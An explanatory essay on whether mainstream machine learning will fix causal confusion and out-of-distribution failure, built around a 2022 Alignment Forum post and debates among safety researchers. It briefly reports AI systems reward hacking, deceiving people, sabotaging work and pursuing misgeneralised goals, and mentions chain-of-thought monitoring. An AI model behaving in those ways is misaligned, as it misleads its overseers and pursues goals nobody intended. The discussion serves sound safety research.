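# Will mainstream machine learning solve causal confusion and out-of-distribution failure without alignment-specific work?

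## Causal confusion, out-of-distribution failure and the origin of the dispute

Causal confusion is an error that a machine-learning model makes about what causes what. It usually comes from relying on a pattern that predicts well in the training data but does not reflect a cause, and it leads to failures when conditions change and the pattern stops holding. Some people who work on AI safety regard it as an ordinary defect that companies and universities will fix because it makes systems work badly. Others think that how it is fixed matters for alignment, the effort to build systems that pursue what people intend. The disagreement goes back to a few sentences in a 2022 blog post.

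### Learning from fixed data

Most machine learning uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), in which an engineer picks a measure of error, collects a dataset, and adjusts the model to make its average error on that dataset as small as possible. Training tends to pick up any pattern that lowers this error, whether or not the pattern reflects a cause.

Offline training uses a dataset fixed in advance, while in online training the system acts as it learns, and its actions help determine which data arrive next. Online data are more informative, because the system can try something and see what happens, but they are slow and expensive to gather, and the system's behaviour may change unexpectedly while it is in use. Large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, begin with a huge offline stage, called pretraining, on a body of text. In the models of 2022, a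 much smaller fine-tuning stage followed, using examples of a particular task or people's judgements of the model's output. The best-known method that uses such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs, a "reward model" is trained to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the main model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

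Robert Kirk and David Krueger, who wrote the 2022 post, explain causal confusion with the example of a man who wears shorts and buys ice cream whenever it is sunny. A model that sees his clothes and his purchases, but never the weather, will find that shorts predict ice cream very well. This correlation is spurious because sunshine is a confounder, which *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) defines as a variable that causes both of the others and so makes them move together with no direct causal link between them. The model's predictions are fine until the man wears shorts because he has run out of trousers. If the model is then given the task of getting him to buy ice cream, what it learned won't help, because giving him shorts will have no effect on what he buys.

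The day without trousers comes from a different distribution than the training data, so it is out-of-distribution (OOD). The change is a concept shift, meaning that the outcome now depends differently on what the model can observe. Models also fail OOD for other reasons, so causal confusion is not the same as OOD failure. But causal confusion often becomes visible only OOD, because the spurious correlation still predicts the outcome within the training distribution.

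The shift can be small. Armengol Urpí and colleagues imagine a robot that learns kitchen tasks from recordings in which the demonstrator always opens the microwave before sliding open the cabinet, so the microwave is open whenever the cabinet is. A robot trained on these recordings may be unable to open the cabinet when the microwave is shut.

### The car that drove worse with more information

The term comes from research on imitation learning, in which a model learns a task from recordings of an expert. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, the model receives what the expert saw at each moment and learns to output what the expert did, which is ERM on a fixed dataset. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, pointed out that in this setting more information can make a model worse. (Their text mostly uses "causal misidentification"; it was the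 phrase in the title that caught on.)

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* gives the example of two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. A driver who is braking at one instant is usually still braking at the next, so the first model learns to brake when the light is on. The second model can't see the light and learns to brake for pedestrians instead. Both make few errors on the recordings, but the first fails on the road, because the light comes on only after the car brakes and the model now has to start the braking itself.

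The mechanism is general. The expert's previous action affects what the camera shows now and tends to resemble the expert's current action. Anything in the image that reveals the previous action therefore correlates with the current one without causing it. This correlation holds while the expert is in control, including in the recordings that engineers hold back for testing, so the standard test cannot expose a model that relies on it. Once the imitator takes over, its own actions determine what it sees next, and the correlation no longer holds. The model then drives badly even though it predicts the expert's actions well. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this as low "open-loop" loss with poor "closed-loop" performance.

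The brake light is a thought experiment. For realistic driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduced figures from an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, who had trained imitators in the near-photorealistic video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two imitators had the same architecture, but one received only an overhead image of the scene, while the other also received a history of the car's recent positions.

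| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The imitator with the history predicted the expert better than the one without it, but covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. These results are consistent with causal confusion but do not prove it. The two collision ranges overlap, and Wang and colleagues did not attribute the result to causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues made that attribution later, citing two other studies in which a history had made an imitator worse.

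Their own controlled tests are firmer evidence. In two simple control tasks (MountainCar and a hopping robot) and three Atari games, they compared imitators that could see the previous action with imitators that could not. The Atari games showed the previous action as a small number on the screen. Imitators that could not see it approached the expert's level as the number of recordings grew, while those that could needed many more recordings or never reached that level. In Pong, the imitator that could see the number made smaller errors on held-out recordings than the one that could not, but scored lower when it played the game.

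Letting the imitator intervene helped. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act under every possible assumption about which inputs were causes, ran it in the environment, and used the rewards to find the right assumption. This closed most of the gap on the two control tasks within tens of episodes. In Pong and one of the other games, the imitator matched a version that had never seen the misleading number. Querying the expert also worked on the control tasks, but not on Atari. The researchers had inserted the misleading information into all of these tasks themselves, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

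Interaction is not always necessary either. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case in which an imitator relies on the previous action, and its remedy needs only recordings. The remedy works only if the designer already knows which variable is misleading. That is reasonable to expect for a driving imitator, but it is much less clear that anyone could list the misleading variables for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

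### Incompetence, wrong goals and the word "alignment"

A car that never brakes is incompetent in its new situation, which makes this a case of capability misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, the system stays competent when conditions change but uses that competence to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) cites the game CoinRun, where agents that had always found the coin on the right could learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

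Causal confusion can produce either failure. Chen and colleagues built small test tasks to study how it enters an agent's goal. In some of them, an agent crosses a grid to a target square while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent in the recordings always walks straight to the target and stops there, still water is a good sign that it has arrived. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of these walks may then reward still water instead of reaching the target, and an agent trained with that reward model can score well by standing still anywhere.

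Behaviour alone does not always show which failure has occurred. Suppose a system whose job is to sell ice cream starts giving away shorts. It may be incompetent, pursuing sales by a method that won't work. Or training may have left it with the goal of getting people into shorts, which it is pursuing very well. To tell which, one would have to know something about what is going on inside the system, or watch it in a situation where it would behave differently under the two explanations, such as a day when shorts are plainly driving customers away and the system can see this.

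Whether either of these failures is an alignment failure depends partly on the definition of alignment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a narrow one. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described "intent alignment" as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition covers motive but not knowledge or skill. In his example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, sincerely believing that the person likes apples. The assistant is aligned but mistaken, and learning the truth would make it more useful but no more aligned. In his talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano said that competence may improve with time, but that alignment is a separate challenge that will probably persist as systems become more sophisticated.

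Others use "alignment" for the outcome. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, separates the two senses. Impact alignment concerns whether people would judge a system's actions to be bad or dangerous. Intent alignment concerns the objective that the system's behaviour appears to serve. A system is intent aligned if the best possible pursuit of that objective would be impact aligned. "Capability robustness" means performing well on that objective even in deployment and off-distribution. Intent alignment and capability robustness together are supposed to give impact alignment. One reader complained in a discussion of the paper that "well" is unclear here. No system can perform well under every conceivable change of conditions, so the definition needs some limit on which changes count. This gap matters for causal confusion because a causally confused system's performance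 depends on which changes it meets.

On the narrow definition, the car that never brakes fails through lack of competence, since its goal may still be to carry its passengers safely. On the impact definition, the crash is bad enough to count as an alignment failure by itself. A system that has acquired the wrong goal is misaligned on both definitions. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether causal confusion is "a capabilities problem". Even if they agree on a definition, they can disagree about how often causal confusion affects a system's goals and what fixing it would do to the system.

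### The post of 2022

Kirk and Krueger, both machine-learning researchers, published "Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis" in 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment. (*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites the post but misdates it to 2023.) As developers increase model size, data and computing power, error falls along smooth curves known as scaling laws. The scaling hypothesis is that these curves will continue, and many people inferred that very large models with simple offline training, plus a little adjustment afterwards, could become generally competent. Partly for this reason, much alignment research of the time, at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the non-profit Redwood Research, focused on large language models. If future powerful systems are scaled-up language models, findings about today's models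 have a good chance of applying to them.

Kirk and Krueger argue that causal confusion could be a serious limitation of this approach, for capabilities, alignment or both. Pretraining is ERM on static data, so it is prone to produce causally confused models. According to a formal argument about causes that the model never observes, more data, or more varied data, will not fix this. Developers then use a model that has only learned to predict in settings where it acts. Its actions create situations that were not in the training data, where the spurious correlations no longer hold. The language model is in the same position as the imitator when it starts to drive. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*, a more optimistic post that refers back to theirs, similarly argues that the model learns to predict a static dataset but later needs to understand the consequences of its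 actions.

As an example of current failures, Kirk and Krueger offered pictures that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, made when asked for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers. The sign was red in eight out of ten pictures, possibly because stop signs in the training data almost always are. One reader argued that the component that matches pictures to captions had rarely had to distinguish captions as similar as "green sign, red flowers" and "red sign, green flowers", and that a small change to its training would fix the failure. Neither side tested this. As in the larger dispute, one side saw a sign of a deep limitation and the other saw an engineering problem.

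Kirk and Krueger's post ranks three things that people hope scaling will deliver by how likely causal confusion is to prevent them, though it does not predict that scaling will fail outright. Causal confusion is most likely to prevent systems from *reasoning with* human concepts, somewhat less likely to prevent them from *understanding* those concepts, and least likely to prevent them from being highly competent, though still likely enough to be worth considering. The post counts competence and understanding as capabilities, and reasoning with human concepts as a matter of alignment. If the ranking is right, causal confusion threatens alignment more than capability, and a very capable system could even explain well what people mean by "harm" or "consent" without using those concepts when it decides what to do.

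They also listed the questions on which their case depends:

1. Does the training data contain spurious correlations?
2. Will large-scale pretraining with ERM pick them up?
3. When a model begins to act in the world, will conditions change too suddenly for continual further training to keep up?
4. Can fine-tuning correct or override the spurious correlations that pretraining has left in the model's internal representations?

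Kirk and Krueger expected the first three to turn out in their favor, strongly enough that any such model that makes decisions would need fine-tuning. They considered the fourth the most important and the most uncertain. Their position was easier to overturn than the title suggests, because favorable results on fine-tuning would remove much of the worry.

### The disputed passage

The last objection Kirk and Krueger consider, which people also raise against other alignment problems, is that causal confusion may be more of a capabilities issue than an alignment issue, in which case "mainstream ML is likely to solve this (if it can be solved)". Mainstream machine learning here means research and engineering aimed at making systems more capable or more useful. Alignment-specific work is research that nobody would do for capability alone. If the objection is right, alignment researchers can leave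 causal confusion to others.

Kirk and Krueger replied that even if mainstream machine learning does solve the problem, it matters how. For alignment research on large language models to remain useful, they wrote, the solution must "not change these models so much that the alignment research won't generalise". This requirement, called the transfer condition here (the label is not theirs), can fail even if the solution works perfectly. A new training method might remove causal confusion but produce systems so unlike the language models of 2022 that findings about those models no longer hold. Their post includes no estimate of how likely this is.

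Kirk and Krueger then partly withdraw this concession. They write that "many powerful capabilities might be accessible without proper causal understanding", and that mainstream research might pursue those capabilities instead. Developers could find that causally confused models are good enough to sell, which would leave them less incentive to fix the confusion. Kirk and Krueger compare this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that cause a model to make gross errors. These examples reveal flaws in a model's internal representations and were still an unsolved problem in 2022, yet they seemed unlikely to stop anyone from deploying the models.

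The passage is only a few sentences long, and it did not persuade all of the post's first readers. The comment *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* repeated the objection almost at once, calling the issue "much more about capabilities than about alignment". The commenter argued that everything that acts in a changing world sometimes misgeneralises, including people, who put lead in petrol. A superintelligence might be confused about something vital to human beings, such as consciousness, but the commenter thought this seemed minor next to the other reasons it might kill everyone. The reply in defence of the post was that the comment had misunderstood its claim. The reply granted that an AI that deserved to be called generally intelligent would, almost by definition, not be causally confused, but held that scaling up static pretraining might never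 produce such an AI.

That answer is a large concession to the commenter. It also makes the transfer condition more important, because if scaled-up pretraining does not lead to general intelligence, another approach will have to, and nobody could say in 2022 how closely that approach would resemble a language model.

The exchange has produced three positions. The first is that ordinary capability research will solve causal confusion and out-of-distribution failure because these problems make products worse. The second is that this may happen, but the resulting systems might be too different for existing alignment findings to apply. The third is that a system can overcome its causal confusion, become thoroughly competent in new situations, and still pursue a goal that nobody intended.

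## The view that ordinary capability research will solve the problem

People who expect ordinary research to deal with causal confusion give different reasons. Some point to what companies will pay for, some to what it means for a system to be highly capable, and some to how much a network can learn about causes from text. One of these arguments could fail even if the others hold, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

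### Companies need products that work

Andrew Critch, a research scientist at UC Berkeley, made the incentive argument in a 2020 overview of AI research areas. He rated ten areas by how much work in them would help "existential safety", by which he meant preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction or worse. OOD robustness got 1 out of 10, the joint lowest score. He also rated each area's neglect, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what he thought was needed, whatever the amount of attention it was getting. Some of his scores out of ten:

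| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said that he had not deferred to other researchers at all in setting them.

Critch attributes the falling neglect to commercial incentives. He wrote that robustness to changing conditions has never been neglected in the history of automation, and probably never will be, because "myopic commercial incentives push so strongly in favor of progress on it". A company cannot roll out a product that breaks whenever its surroundings change. He allowed a partial exception for reinforcement learning, where robustness had been somewhat neglected, though less so in 2020 than in 2015, "partly thanks to AI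 safety (broadly construed) taking off". This exception is a problem for the argument, because reinforcement learning systems act and so change their own later inputs, which is the setting where causal confusion causes harm. By Critch's own account, commercial incentives were not the only reason neglect fell there.

Critch gave two reasons for robustness's low helpfulness score. The first is that progress on robustness will mostly help companies deploy more AI, sooner. The second is that researchers in the area seldom think at length about society and human values, which he thought left the field "sort of collectively blind to the consequences of the technologies it will help build". Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, summarised the overview as giving robustness a low score mainly because companies already want it, but neither of Critch's reasons is that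 companies will solve the problem.

One reader of the overview questioned the assumption behind this, that companies release a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, such as 99 per cent. Under that assumption, better robustness research lets a company release its system sooner but doesn't make the released system more reliable. The reader thought it more plausible that companies trade reliability off against other qualities, such as speed, and release a system when the combination is good enough. Better robustness research would then make released systems more reliable and somewhat slower, which would be a gain for safety. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly right, and that robustness research therefore "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time". He added that he was not telling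 anyone to fear such research for shortening timelines, only that it did little for humanity's long-term fate.

Neither of them offered evidence about how companies decide, which probably differs between self-driving cars and chatbots. The same reader had a better objection. The reader wrote that OOD research basically aims to find out whether a system will keep some property when developers can only test for it during training. Many people think that much of the expected harm from AI will come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training. If they are right, OOD failure is close to the centre of the safety problem, and Critch's two reasons don't justify a score of 1 out of 10.

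Critch's view of where the danger lies helps explain his ranking. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he discussed a long research agenda that he had written with David Krueger, later the co-author of the post on causal confusion. Critch thought that existential risk would most likely come from externalities, the harms to everyone else that arise when many AI systems and their owners compete. No single customer pays to prevent these harms. He therefore wanted safety researchers to work on problems that industry would neglect, and he gave robustness as an example of a problem that industry would work on anyway.

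If the incentive argument is sound, companies will put a great deal of effort into robustness until their products are reliable enough to sell. That effort could still fail, and a product reliable enough to sell may not be reliable enough for every purpose.

### Shah's partial agreement

Shah replied that he disagreed with Critch's ranking of the risks but might agree with him about incentives. He had estimated a 10% risk of existentially bad failures of intent alignment if "longtermists" (people who give great weight to the far future, and who fund or do much of the work on AI risk) did nothing about it. He said his estimate was that low mainly because the existing incentives were strong. If they did agree on incentives, their main disagreement was about governance, where Shah was "a lot more optimistic".

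The 10% comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019. Shah gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimising against people, before adjusting for what other researchers believed. He expected AI to develop gradually, so that systems would fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically. He also expected developers to fix the underlying fault instead of patching the symptom and redeploying. As an example, he said that a great deal of research on fairness followed once someone noticed that AI systems were unfair, even though companies kept deploying them, which he thought was the right decision. He admitted that several people would reject this step of his argument, and that he wasn't sure why their intuitions differed from his.

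He also said that if AI caused extinction, it would almost certainly be by deceiving people. A system that can deceive people on that scale understands very well what its actions cause. The 10% is therefore an estimate of the risk from competent systems with bad aims, and doesn't measure whether causal confusion will persist. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a similar warning about a 10% figure of his own. He said it covered only the case where people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI "wasn't even trying" to do so, and left out most of what people normally worry about.

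### A confused system is not yet a capable one

The argument from definition is that a system badly wrong about cause and effect will fail at most things worth doing, so somebody must have solved the problem by the time any system deserves to be called superintelligent. This argument does not depend on a forecast about markets.

In a comment that called causal confusion "much more about capabilities than about alignment", the independent researcher Roman Leventov argued that misgeneralisation was inevitable, because inventions such as money and the internet keep shifting the distributions of many variables, and because a component of a complex system, however intelligent, never knows the full effect of its actions on the whole. (He also appealed to Gödel's incompleteness, without explaining the connection.) The comment is often taken to mean that ordinary capability research will solve the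 problem, but if he is right, no research programme, mainstream or otherwise, will solve it completely. Leventov set the problem aside because he thought other dangers were larger and could not see what anyone could do about this one.

Kirk, defending the post, said that a general intelligence would almost by definition not be causally confused. He reconciled this with the post by writing that, in practice, misgeneralisation is probably a spectrum, and models can be more or less confused about how the world works. If so, high capability rules out confusion about the causes that the capability depends on, but not about other causes. For example, a system that sells ice cream well in all weathers must have a decent grasp of what makes people buy ice cream, but it need not understand things that make no difference to sales.

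The definition also doesn't establish when a system that meets it will exist, or what people will use until then. It implies only that a system with one property will have another. Kirk's point is reassuring only if nobody will rely heavily on a system that doesn't meet the definition, and Kirk and Krueger had already warned that developers might deploy confused models anyway.

A different use of definitions goes back to Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which defines alignment narrowly, as a matter of motives alone. Under this definition, a causally confused system with good motives is aligned, and removing its confusion is not alignment work. Christiano conceded that a broader definition would be defensible, but preferred the narrow one partly because he thought the broad one included many subproblems that were much less urgent and would probably need totally different techniques.

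That preference is a judgement about priorities, which the definition cannot prove. A failure that counts as incompetence can still be serious. Christiano's essay lists building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one among the mistakes that an aligned AI could make. It also says that fixing an AI's errors is not part of alignment "except insofar as" it is part of getting the AI to try to do what the operator wants. This exception matters for causal confusion because confusion can enter when a system acquires its aims, as it did with the reward model that could learn to value still water over reaching the target. Whether the exception applies in a given case depends on how training shaped the system.

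If the argument from definition is sound, a system cannot be both extremely capable and extremely confused about the same matters, and some causal errors aren't alignment failures under one reasonable use of the term.

### Learning about causes from text

The remaining argument is about how the problem might go away, and it drew the longest exchange under the 2022 post. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that pretraining text is full of people discussing causes. To predict it well, a model would ultimately have to learn general principles (correlation is not causation, causes precede effects and act locally) as well as particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides and tiny organisms cause mould. A model that knew all this could make reasonable guesses about what would happen when a model like itself began to interact with the world. Reinforcement learning on real interactions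 would then improve the guesses. Evans added that most of his own ability to draw causal conclusions came from passive learning, since he had learned science from books and papers rather than by running his own randomised trials.

Another commenter disagreed about the human case, arguing that babies learn causality by acting on the world, for example by dropping objects and moving their limbs. Babies try different things in nearly identical situations, which comes close to a controlled trial, whereas language models see only text. Evans answered that dropping things teaches basic physics but helps much less with uncertain relationships among three or more variables. People routinely make spurious inferences about such relationships unless they have been taught better, and the modern understanding of causality took centuries to develop. He granted that his point about human learning was speculative.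 He thought it mattered more whether a vast amount of pretraining plus a little reinforcement learning could substitute for human experience, and he expected that it probably could, given how well pretraining had worked so far.

This is a strong reply to one version of Kirk and Krueger's case. Training text that mentions the man's shorts and his ice cream may also include an explanation that people buy ice cream because the weather is hot. The model's training data then states the cause, even though the model has never intervened on anything.

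Krueger distinguished two things Evans might have meant. If the claim was about behaviour, he agreed that models would probably learn to imitate human talk about causality, and that this would take some causal reasoning. He doubted that they would learn it *robustly* with a reasonable amount of scaling, though he called that "highly plausible". If the claim was about what happens inside the model, he was much more sceptical, and said he classed such arguments as "deep learning is magic". He wanted to see a demonstration of when models reason with the statements they have read, rather than just repeat them.

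Evans pressed Krueger on robustness. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do well on mathematical word problems that it had not been fine-tuned on, which was astonishing by the standards of 2018. Causal reasoning did not seem different in kind to Evans, and he asked why it should be out of reach, especially if the model could also use a calculator. Krueger replied that doing well on a certain distribution of problems is very different from doing mathematics robustly. People make mathematical errors too, but he thought that neural networks made errors of an importantly different type. He objected that adding external tools changed the question, but he conceded that tools were likely to be critical and said he was "much more optimistic about that path". He still thought that how the system reasons internally was likely to be critical for alignment, and tools did not necessarily address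 that.

Krueger and Evans had moved closer on capability by the end of the exchange. Krueger could accept that a language model with tools might one day behave like a competent causal reasoner and still hold that alignment researchers had a problem. Evans's argument, if sound, shows that the methods of 2022 could produce competent behaviour. Neither that argument nor better scores on causal questions would address Krueger's worry about the model's internals.

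Another commenter offered a reason why the internals might improve as well. Training a network to predict its data in effect compresses the data, and a spurious pattern such as the link between shorts and ice cream is shallow, so it compresses little. As models grow and compress more, fewer strategies can achieve the required compression. The true causal structure always remains among them, while the shallow patterns gradually drop out. The commenter also suspected that the confusions would be independent enough to cancel out.

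This idea has a gap where Kirk and Krueger's argument applies. If nothing in the data reveals the weather, no compressor can do better than the link from shorts to ice cream. The commenter partly acknowledged this, expecting (with "high uncertainty") that the data would usually lack the variables needed to correct for confounding, and noting that observational data generally cannot rule out hidden confounders. The idea therefore depends on a very large body of text revealing most confounders somewhere. The comment illustrates this with a thought experiment in which it matters whether a passage comes from Reddit, but most passages don't identify their source. From the passages that do, a model might learn to estimate how likely the others are to come from Reddit.

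Leventov made a related objection to the formal argument. A deep network can invent variables that nobody recorded, such as "something that is a confounder of shorts, sunscreen, and ice-cream". Mendel inferred hereditary factors that he could not see, after all. The defenders of the post replied that a statically trained model can hypothesise such variables but can never know which hypothesis is right without labels for where the data came from, or data from interventions. Mendel had the second kind, because he chose which plants to cross. (What can and cannot be proved here is a matter for the theory of causal learning.)

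Another reader doubted that the spurious patterns would drop out at all. Both the causal model and the spurious correlations help with prediction, so a network trained to reduce its error should learn both. This seems more likely than the compression story. If the network does learn both, the optimist needs a way to make it use the causal model when it acts. One commenter cited *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, whose title suggests that retraining a small part of the network may be enough.

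Kirk and Krueger's side was less hopeful about continual fine-tuning on new data with the same predictive training. A reader asked why a confused model could not fail at first, learn from acting, and stop being confused. The reply was that more of the same training may only replace the old spurious correlations with ones that hold in the new setting, so the model performs well only until the next change. Continual training on the model's own interactions would be better, according to the reply, but might not be enough.

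*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* also expects progress to continue if the large companies work out how to train models to predict the effects of actions. The post agrees that developers have been scaling the wrong thing. In its notation, models learn P(X | Y), how likely X is when one observes Y, but a system that acts needs P(X | do(A)), how likely X is when it does A. Someone can therefore believe that Kirk and Krueger were right about static pretraining and still believe that mainstream research will fix the problems they found.

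### Solved, solved in time, and left to others

"Mainstream machine learning will handle it" can mean that the problem will be solved, that it will be solved before it does serious harm, or that alignment researchers should therefore leave it alone. People move from one claim to another without noticing, though each step needs its own premise.

The easiest of these claims to believe is that the problem will be solved *eventually*. There are strong incentives to solve it and a plausible mechanism for doing so, provided that "solved" means something like "no longer a common cause of failure" rather than "gone".

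Whether the problem will be solved in time depends on whether robustness improves faster than deployment proceeds, and incentives speed up both. If Critch is right that companies deploy systems as soon as they are reliable enough, robustness research determines the date of deployment, and robustness is never comfortably ahead. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) uses aviation to show how slowly safety can improve even when everyone wants it to. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100. According to the essay, AI does not have 50 years, because it might go from the equivalent of bicycles to that of spaceships in a decade. General-purpose AI also lacks a single outcome to measure, such as whether a plane landed safely.

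Shah is more hopeful about timing. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he described a practical kind of alignment research in which people find what is going wrong now, forecast what will go wrong over the next year or so, and fix it with fairly normal machine learning. He said this work "looks very, very, very similar to capabilities research", so if AI greatly accelerates one, it should be able to accelerate the other, provided developers are willing to spend the computing power on safety. This directly supports the view that the boundary between mainstream and alignment-specific work is thin. But he also said that while capabilities tend to advance smoothly, a model's tendency to behave badly could change a good deal from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects on it. If so, steady gains in capability would be a poor guide to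 how a model will behave.

Whether alignment researchers should leave the problem alone depends on what else they could work on, as well as on how likely failure is. In the conversation with AI Impacts, Christiano calculated that a thousandth of a five-percentage-point reduction in risk is one chance in 20,000, which he considered "a good deal". Like Christiano, Shah doesn't expect catastrophic misalignment by default, and he told Wiblin that no argument for it was strong enough to change that. But he has spent his career working to prevent it because he finds it plausible enough to justify a lot of effort.

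Shah also gave a practical reason to doubt that problems inside companies solve themselves. A model like Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and a change meant to improve one can unexpectedly affect others. He advised outsiders to think of the companies as "apathetic" rather than hostile. They care about safety but can make only a few safety changes at a time, and somebody has to show them exactly what to do and why it won't damage anything else.

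Shah has moved some way towards Critch on what else is worth doing. In 2020 he was the more optimistic of the two about governance. By the end of 2025 he expected technical safety work to keep up with accelerating capabilities but governance to fall behind, and he named speeding up governance as one of the two things he would do if he had to change careers. That is a respectable case for having an additional researcher work on something other than robustness. It rests on a judgement about which areas are short of people, so it would hold even if causal confusion were still unsolved.

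## The view that the solution could outdate alignment research on language models

An alignment researcher who studies language models might feel free to ignore causal confusion if they expect mainstream machine learning to solve it. Kirk and Krueger reply to this researcher, who assumes both that other people will fix causal confusion and that the fix will leave alignment research on language models usable. Commercial incentives are a reason to believe the first assumption but have no bearing on the second.

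With the missing steps filled in, the reply goes like this:

1. Mainstream machine learning will solve causal confusion. (Kirk and Krueger grant this for the sake of argument.)
2. The solution will change something about language models, whether the data, the training objective, the architecture or the way people deploy them.
3. People can count on a finding about today's models holding for a later system only if that system keeps the features on which the finding depends.
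4. The solution may remove some of those features.
5. Conclusion: even if mainstream machine learning solves the problem, alignment research on today's language models may not apply to the systems that result.

Alignment research on language models could still remain useful. But expecting somebody else to solve these problems isn't enough to justify continuing the research as before, because their solution might make it outdated. Whether a finding applies to a later system depends on whether that system keeps the specific feature the finding needs, not on how closely it resembles a language model overall. Even an almost identical system could lack that feature, while one that differs in most ways could still have it.

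The reply depends mostly on the post's main thesis that ERM on a static dataset leaves a model causally confused however much data developers add. If the thesis is right, developers will have to change something other than scale, and alignment findings might depend on what they change. If it is wrong and scale is enough, future systems will be larger versions of the ones researchers already study. The transfer condition is therefore a bigger concern for optimists who expect new methods to solve the problem than for those who expect scale to solve it. Kirk and Krueger accept the consequence for their own field, writing that anyone who becomes less certain that scaling leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI) should also become less certain about "prosaic" alignment methods, which assume that future systems will come from known techniques.

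However, if the present recipe fails, a small change might be enough to fix it. Kirk and Krueger's formal argument applies only when training examples aren't labeled with the environment they came from. Adding those labels would be a modest change to the dataset, and the result could still be a language model in every respect that matters to alignment researchers.

### What it takes for research to generalise

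"Generalise" means something different for each kind of alignment research. A training method generalises if it has the same effect on the new system. RLHF makes some of the many behaviours a language model learned in pretraining more likely. It could have a very different effect on a system that lacks those behaviours.

Behavioural findings, which are claims about what models do, can easily become outdated because a new training process can change behaviour without anyone intending it. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) discusses an Anthropic finding that steps to reduce reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) in language models also reduced deception and sabotage. An OpenAI employee thought this should make everyone more confident that alignment is solvable. The essay calls the result hopeful but says that progress on language models doesn't guarantee progress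 on AI in general. The finding might not hold for a new kind of system, but researchers can often reuse the question and the experimental design. They could put the new system in the same hackable test environments, let it learn to cheat, and see what else it starts doing.

Methods from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, can also carry over to new systems even when the findings don't. Many tools split a network's activity into components, only a few of which are active at any time, and then work out what each component represents from the contexts that activate it. A catalogue of one model's components is no use for another model, but the method might work on any system with broad knowledge, because such a system needs only a little of what it knows for a given task. Some researchers also hope that different systems trained on the same world will form similar internal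 representations, a hypothesis that, if true, would let people translate from a familiar system to an unfamiliar one. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* takes a more doubtful view and warns that current techniques might not apply outside the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers, only works if the system produces one.

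Evaluations can fail to generalise while appearing to work. Most need only a system's inputs and outputs, so people could run them on almost anything. A questionnaire that reliably identifies sycophantic language models would also produce a score for a very different system, but that score might predict nothing about that system's behaviour.

Conceptual arguments hold wherever their premises do. For example, Kirk and Krueger's argument assumes ERM, static data and causes that the model never observes. None of these premises depends on transformers, so the argument would still apply after a complete change of architecture. It would stop applying if developers switched to training online.

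### What each of the five solutions would change

Kirk and Krueger list five possible solutions, from the obvious to the speculative. The simplest is to find training data that matches the situations in which people will use the model. They consider this intractable in practice, especially for tasks that people have rarely or never demonstrated. If it did work, the architecture and objective could stay the same, and interpretability tools and most evaluations should still apply.

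The solution could outdate findings that depend on the training data being human writing. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Garriga-Alonso credits pretraining on human data with producing a system that "understands human values fairly innately now". According to the article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees, and current efforts such as Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude rest on this understanding. If developers replaced much of the human writing with, say, records of machines acting in simulations, a model might learn more about causes and less about people. Smaller changes to the data could matter too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* considers the hypothesis of "self-fulfilling misalignment", that models trained on depictions of malicious AI come to behave that way.

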